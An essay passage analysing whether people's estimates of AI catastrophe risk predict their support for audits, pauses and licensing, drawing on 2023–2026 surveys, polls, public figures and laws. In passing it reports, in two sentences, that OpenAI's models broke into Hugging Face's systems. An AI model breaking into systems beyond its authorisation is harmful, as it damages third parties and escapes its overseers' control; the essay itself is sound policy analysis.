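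Some governments have based rules on computing power instead. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would leave a future regulator to write the safety rules. AI companies still largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to meet it.

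## What people with low and high estimates support

If even a low probability of catastrophe is reason enough to act, people with low estimates should support some measures. They should also disagree more with people who have high estimates as the measures become more burdensome, if the size of the probability determines which measures are worthwhile. The available surveys are consistent with both predictions. Some AI researchers who consider catastrophic risks overstated still want their colleagues to worry about them, and researchers disagree widely about how fast to build advanced AI. None of these surveys shows what people with estimates below 0.4% support, which would be the most important evidence for the argument.

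### Surveys of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring the relationship between people's estimates and what they support. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked when we should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

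Respondents' views on when they wanted this kind of AI correlated strongly with how serious they thought the risk was. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). This is what one would expect if perceived risk affects whether people support a measure with drawbacks, such as delay.

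Respondents agreed much more about modest measures. While 43% thought catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The table gives the average agreement in each group.

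| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about them | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most likely to consider the risks overstated, yet they also most strongly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. This fits the claim that people who are not very worried will still support inexpensive precautions. However, fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry and only about ten were safety researchers, so a few different answers could have changed the pattern.

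Field didn't ask for probabilities, so someone who calls the risks overstated might put them at 1% instead of 20%, or at zero. The correlation may also have another cause. Field found that respondents tended to see future AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may be unable to control. Someone who sees it as a tool may consider the risk small and also expect a slowdown to achieve nothing. In that case, a higher estimate of the risk wouldn't necessarily make them support a slowdown.

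In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. These results are for the whole group, so they don't show whether the researchers with the lowest estimates also wanted more safety research.

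The same research group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The lower quartile of estimates for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 1%, so at most a quarter of the respondents, about 400 people, could have given less than 1%. In a survey as small as Field's, a quarter would be at most 28 people, too few to compare their support for several measures with any precision.

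A more recent survey did ask about both risk and pace, but it was also small. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Since about 55% wanted a slowdown or a pause, some of them probably put the risk below 10%. But this doesn't show that someone who puts it at 0.38% would want either.

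### Comparing a risk with one's own limit

Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security professionals to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and give the highest risk they would accept. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths caused by AI. That is about 0.12% of humanity, far below the 2022 tournament's threshold of 10%.

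According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. Of those who also gave the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the actual risk at or above that limit. If both figures describe the same people, at least 21% gave an estimate below 5% that still met or exceeded their limit. So some people consider a fairly low estimate too high, as the argument requires. But 39% put the risk below their limit, which suggests that security professionals disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

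It is less clear what the 61% wanted to do about it. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes the limit as the highest risk they would accept while pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. A respondent whose estimate was above that limit might want to stop competing, or to continue with better safeguards. Of the 42 who answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard: 36% preferred a mix of federal and sector rules, 31% preferred standards for each sector, and 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements for every sector. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey.

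*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey about risk and priorities, conducted at a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. This avoids a problem with many other estimates, which may already assume that governments will act.

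Before the talk, 57% of the 89 people who completed both surveys put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more, while 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. So at least 36% agreed despite giving a risk below 40%. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and agreeing didn't commit them to any action. The lowest answer on the scale was "Under 5%", which covers both 4% and one in a billion.

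### What the public wants

Surveys of the public have much larger samples, but most of them record worry in words rather than as probabilities. In September 2026, the polling company Public First asked about 2,100 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* reports that 17% said it was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. On a separate question, 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue it.

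Worry and support for a pause did not match exactly. The 48% of Americans who wanted a pause outnumber the 37% who considered destruction almost certain or the risk significant, so at least 11% wanted a pause while seeing a moderate risk at most. At least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. These totals don't show how strongly the two answers were related, and "moderate" could mean almost any probability.

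According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, respondents to the question about a pause chose between pausing because AI was already advanced enough and continuing because more powerful models would bring great benefits. A person could therefore choose the pause because they were satisfied with present AI, without thinking about extinction.

Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In the CBS News poll of mid-September, 55% said American AI companies should slow down or stop development. About a week later, Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should slow down or stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% said yes. The share who wanted to stop was 12% in the first poll and 30% in the second. Some opinions may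 have changed in that week, but the safety condition probably explains much of the difference, because it makes a halt sound temporary and gives a reason for it.

The difference between the two polls is almost as large as the gap between the parties within the CBS poll, where 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted to slow down or stop. But support for strict measures can cross party lines. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll in which 63% of Republican voters supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. These polls suggest that a majority would accept drastic measures, at least before hearing about the downsides. The polls can't show whether people would accept such measures on the basis of a 0.38% risk.

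### Five public positions

Well-known participants in the debate have made more specific recommendations than survey respondents have. The table compares five positions, from people who reject such estimates or give very low ones to people who expect disaster.

| Person | View of the danger | Main recommendation | Slowing development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reject all numerical estimates | Resilience, and policies that help even if the danger is negligible | Oppose restrictions on development |
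| Yann LeCun | Extinction less likely than from an asteroid | Keep control of AI out of a few hands | Rejected the 2023 call for a pause |
| Gary Marcus | Extinction "pretty unlikely", a Covid-scale disaster much less so | Safety review before wide release | Signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Wants a coordinated slower pace |
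| Nate Soares | Disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | International agreement | Wants a halt |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at limiting harm and recovering from it. In the new introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that a focus on extinction and superintelligence works against a broader kind of safety, and they want a "big tent" movement. They would therefore support some of the same measures as people who fear extinction, but to address other dangers.

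LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, worries about measures that others consider cheap. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see. An audit that costs a large company very little could be a serious expense for a small competitor or a group that releases its models openly. Someone with LeCun's priorities might therefore oppose it, even if society could easily afford it.

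Marcus is the clearest exception to the expected pattern. He considers extinction unlikely, but in 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies released AI widely. Such a review is much closer to licensing than to research or monitoring. He also signed the open letter that year calling for a six-month pause. His fear of smaller disasters may explain these positions better than his estimate of extinction does.

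*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Despite this high estimate, he runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors.

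Samuel Marks of Anthropic cited commercial incentives to explain why developers continue despite the risk, along with their belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, according to Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*. Someone who believes this can think the risk is very high and still expect a halt by one company to make things worse. Soares and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that covers everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* holds that stopping the race would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments.

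Across the five positions, more worried people generally want slower development. But Marcus supported a pause even though his estimate of extinction risk was low, and Amodei keeps building advanced AI even though his is high. Five well-known positions are not a representative sample. Journalists may pay more attention to sceptics who oppose every restriction and worried people who demand a halt than to people whose views fit this pattern less well.

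### What governments have enacted

Governments have adopted some measures without settling how likely catastrophe is. Legislators worried about extinction and those worried about fraud can both want independent checks on an AI company's claims. In September 2026, California adopted bills on independent verification and a register of AI auditors, and Illinois enacted an AI audit law the same year.

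The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also avoid the dispute over estimates, because they don't require a numerical probability of catastrophe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, which include requesting that a company restrict or withdraw a model. To use these powers, the Commission needs a reason to be concerned about the particular model.

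Experts disagree about how soon governments will go further. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel's predictions about when governments will restrict dangerous models before release. Forecasters who expected restrictions soon thought the EU's new powers could lead to the first ones, and saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities. Those who expected restrictions later thought voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action. These predictions are not recommendations, since a forecaster could expect a restriction and still oppose it.

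The laws are some evidence that measures can pass without agreement on p(doom), but weaker evidence that people with low estimates support them. A law needs only a majority, so it may pass without votes from legislators who think the danger is negligible. Some politicians also oppose fairly modest rules. TVW reports that President Donald Trump signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. He chose instead a voluntary partnership in which companies let US intelligence agencies check the most advanced models before release. So he accepts testing but may not accept a legal requirement for it.

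### The dispute over pace

People have found it much harder to agree on slowing development than on testing and audits. Even in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI employees asked only for help building the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), perhaps because the letter did not commit anyone to an immediate slowdown.

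Some signatories wanted to go further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more tentative. After the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. By mid-September, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all backed slower development, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

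Trump refused. Hendrix quotes him as saying that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". This is a disagreement about a costly measure, as the second prediction requires, but it isn't clearly a disagreement about probability. Trump's stated concern was losing the race, so a higher estimate of the risk might not change his mind. Many of his supporters seem to make the same trade-off. In the Public First poll, almost half of his 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead required taking risks. They were still slightly more likely to support a pause (44%) than oppose one (40%).

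A slowdown also requires companies to cooperate, while a single company can let auditors in on its own. Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, the agreement could look like collusion and break American antitrust law. Some of the resistance to slowing down may therefore come from doubts that it would work or be legal. If a survey's only question were "Should AI companies slow down?", its results would not separate these doubts from disagreement about the danger.

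### Other reasons for supporting a measure

People can support audits for reasons other than extinction, so even near-universal support wouldn't show that they consider a 0.38% risk of extinction high enough to justify audits. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analyses 3,718 answers to a survey in which University College London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and job losses were all more common. Because the question asked for people's greatest worry, many researchers who gave other answers may also fear extinction, but they clearly have other reasons to want AI companies to be careful.

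In a survey of AI researchers covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and Coxon warned of extinction, a Fox News poll found that 59% of American voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Experts can also expect catastrophes much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Catastrophic outcomes included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Someone who expects a $100 billion loss has good reason to support testing and audits, whatever they think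 about extinction. The experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Commercial interests can push people to support or oppose regulation. According to TVW, some sceptics think warnings of doom could lead to rules that favour large companies over smaller ones. If they are right, a large company might support licensing even if it considered the risk tiny. Investors, in turn, have an incentive to oppose rules that threaten growth. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, dismissed the fears of extinction as nonsense, according to Dnes.bg. These incentives don't prove that either side is insincere, but they make its support or opposition weaker evidence about the risk it would accept.

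People who agree that AI is dangerous may still oppose regulation because they distrust government. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could oppose licensing because officials might enforce it badly or use it to control information, while someone who puts it at 0.1% might support licensing because they trust regulators more than AI companies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, respondents wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions were prepared to provide them.

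A better survey could separate these reasons by asking people whether they would still support a measure if AI could not cause extinction. Suppose 80% of people with estimates below 0.4% support mandatory audits, and 75% of the same group say they would support them even without that risk. The risk of extinction would then account for only five percentage points of the support. If support for a slowdown fell from 30% to 10% on the same question, the risk would account for 20 points, even though fewer people supported a slowdown to begin with.
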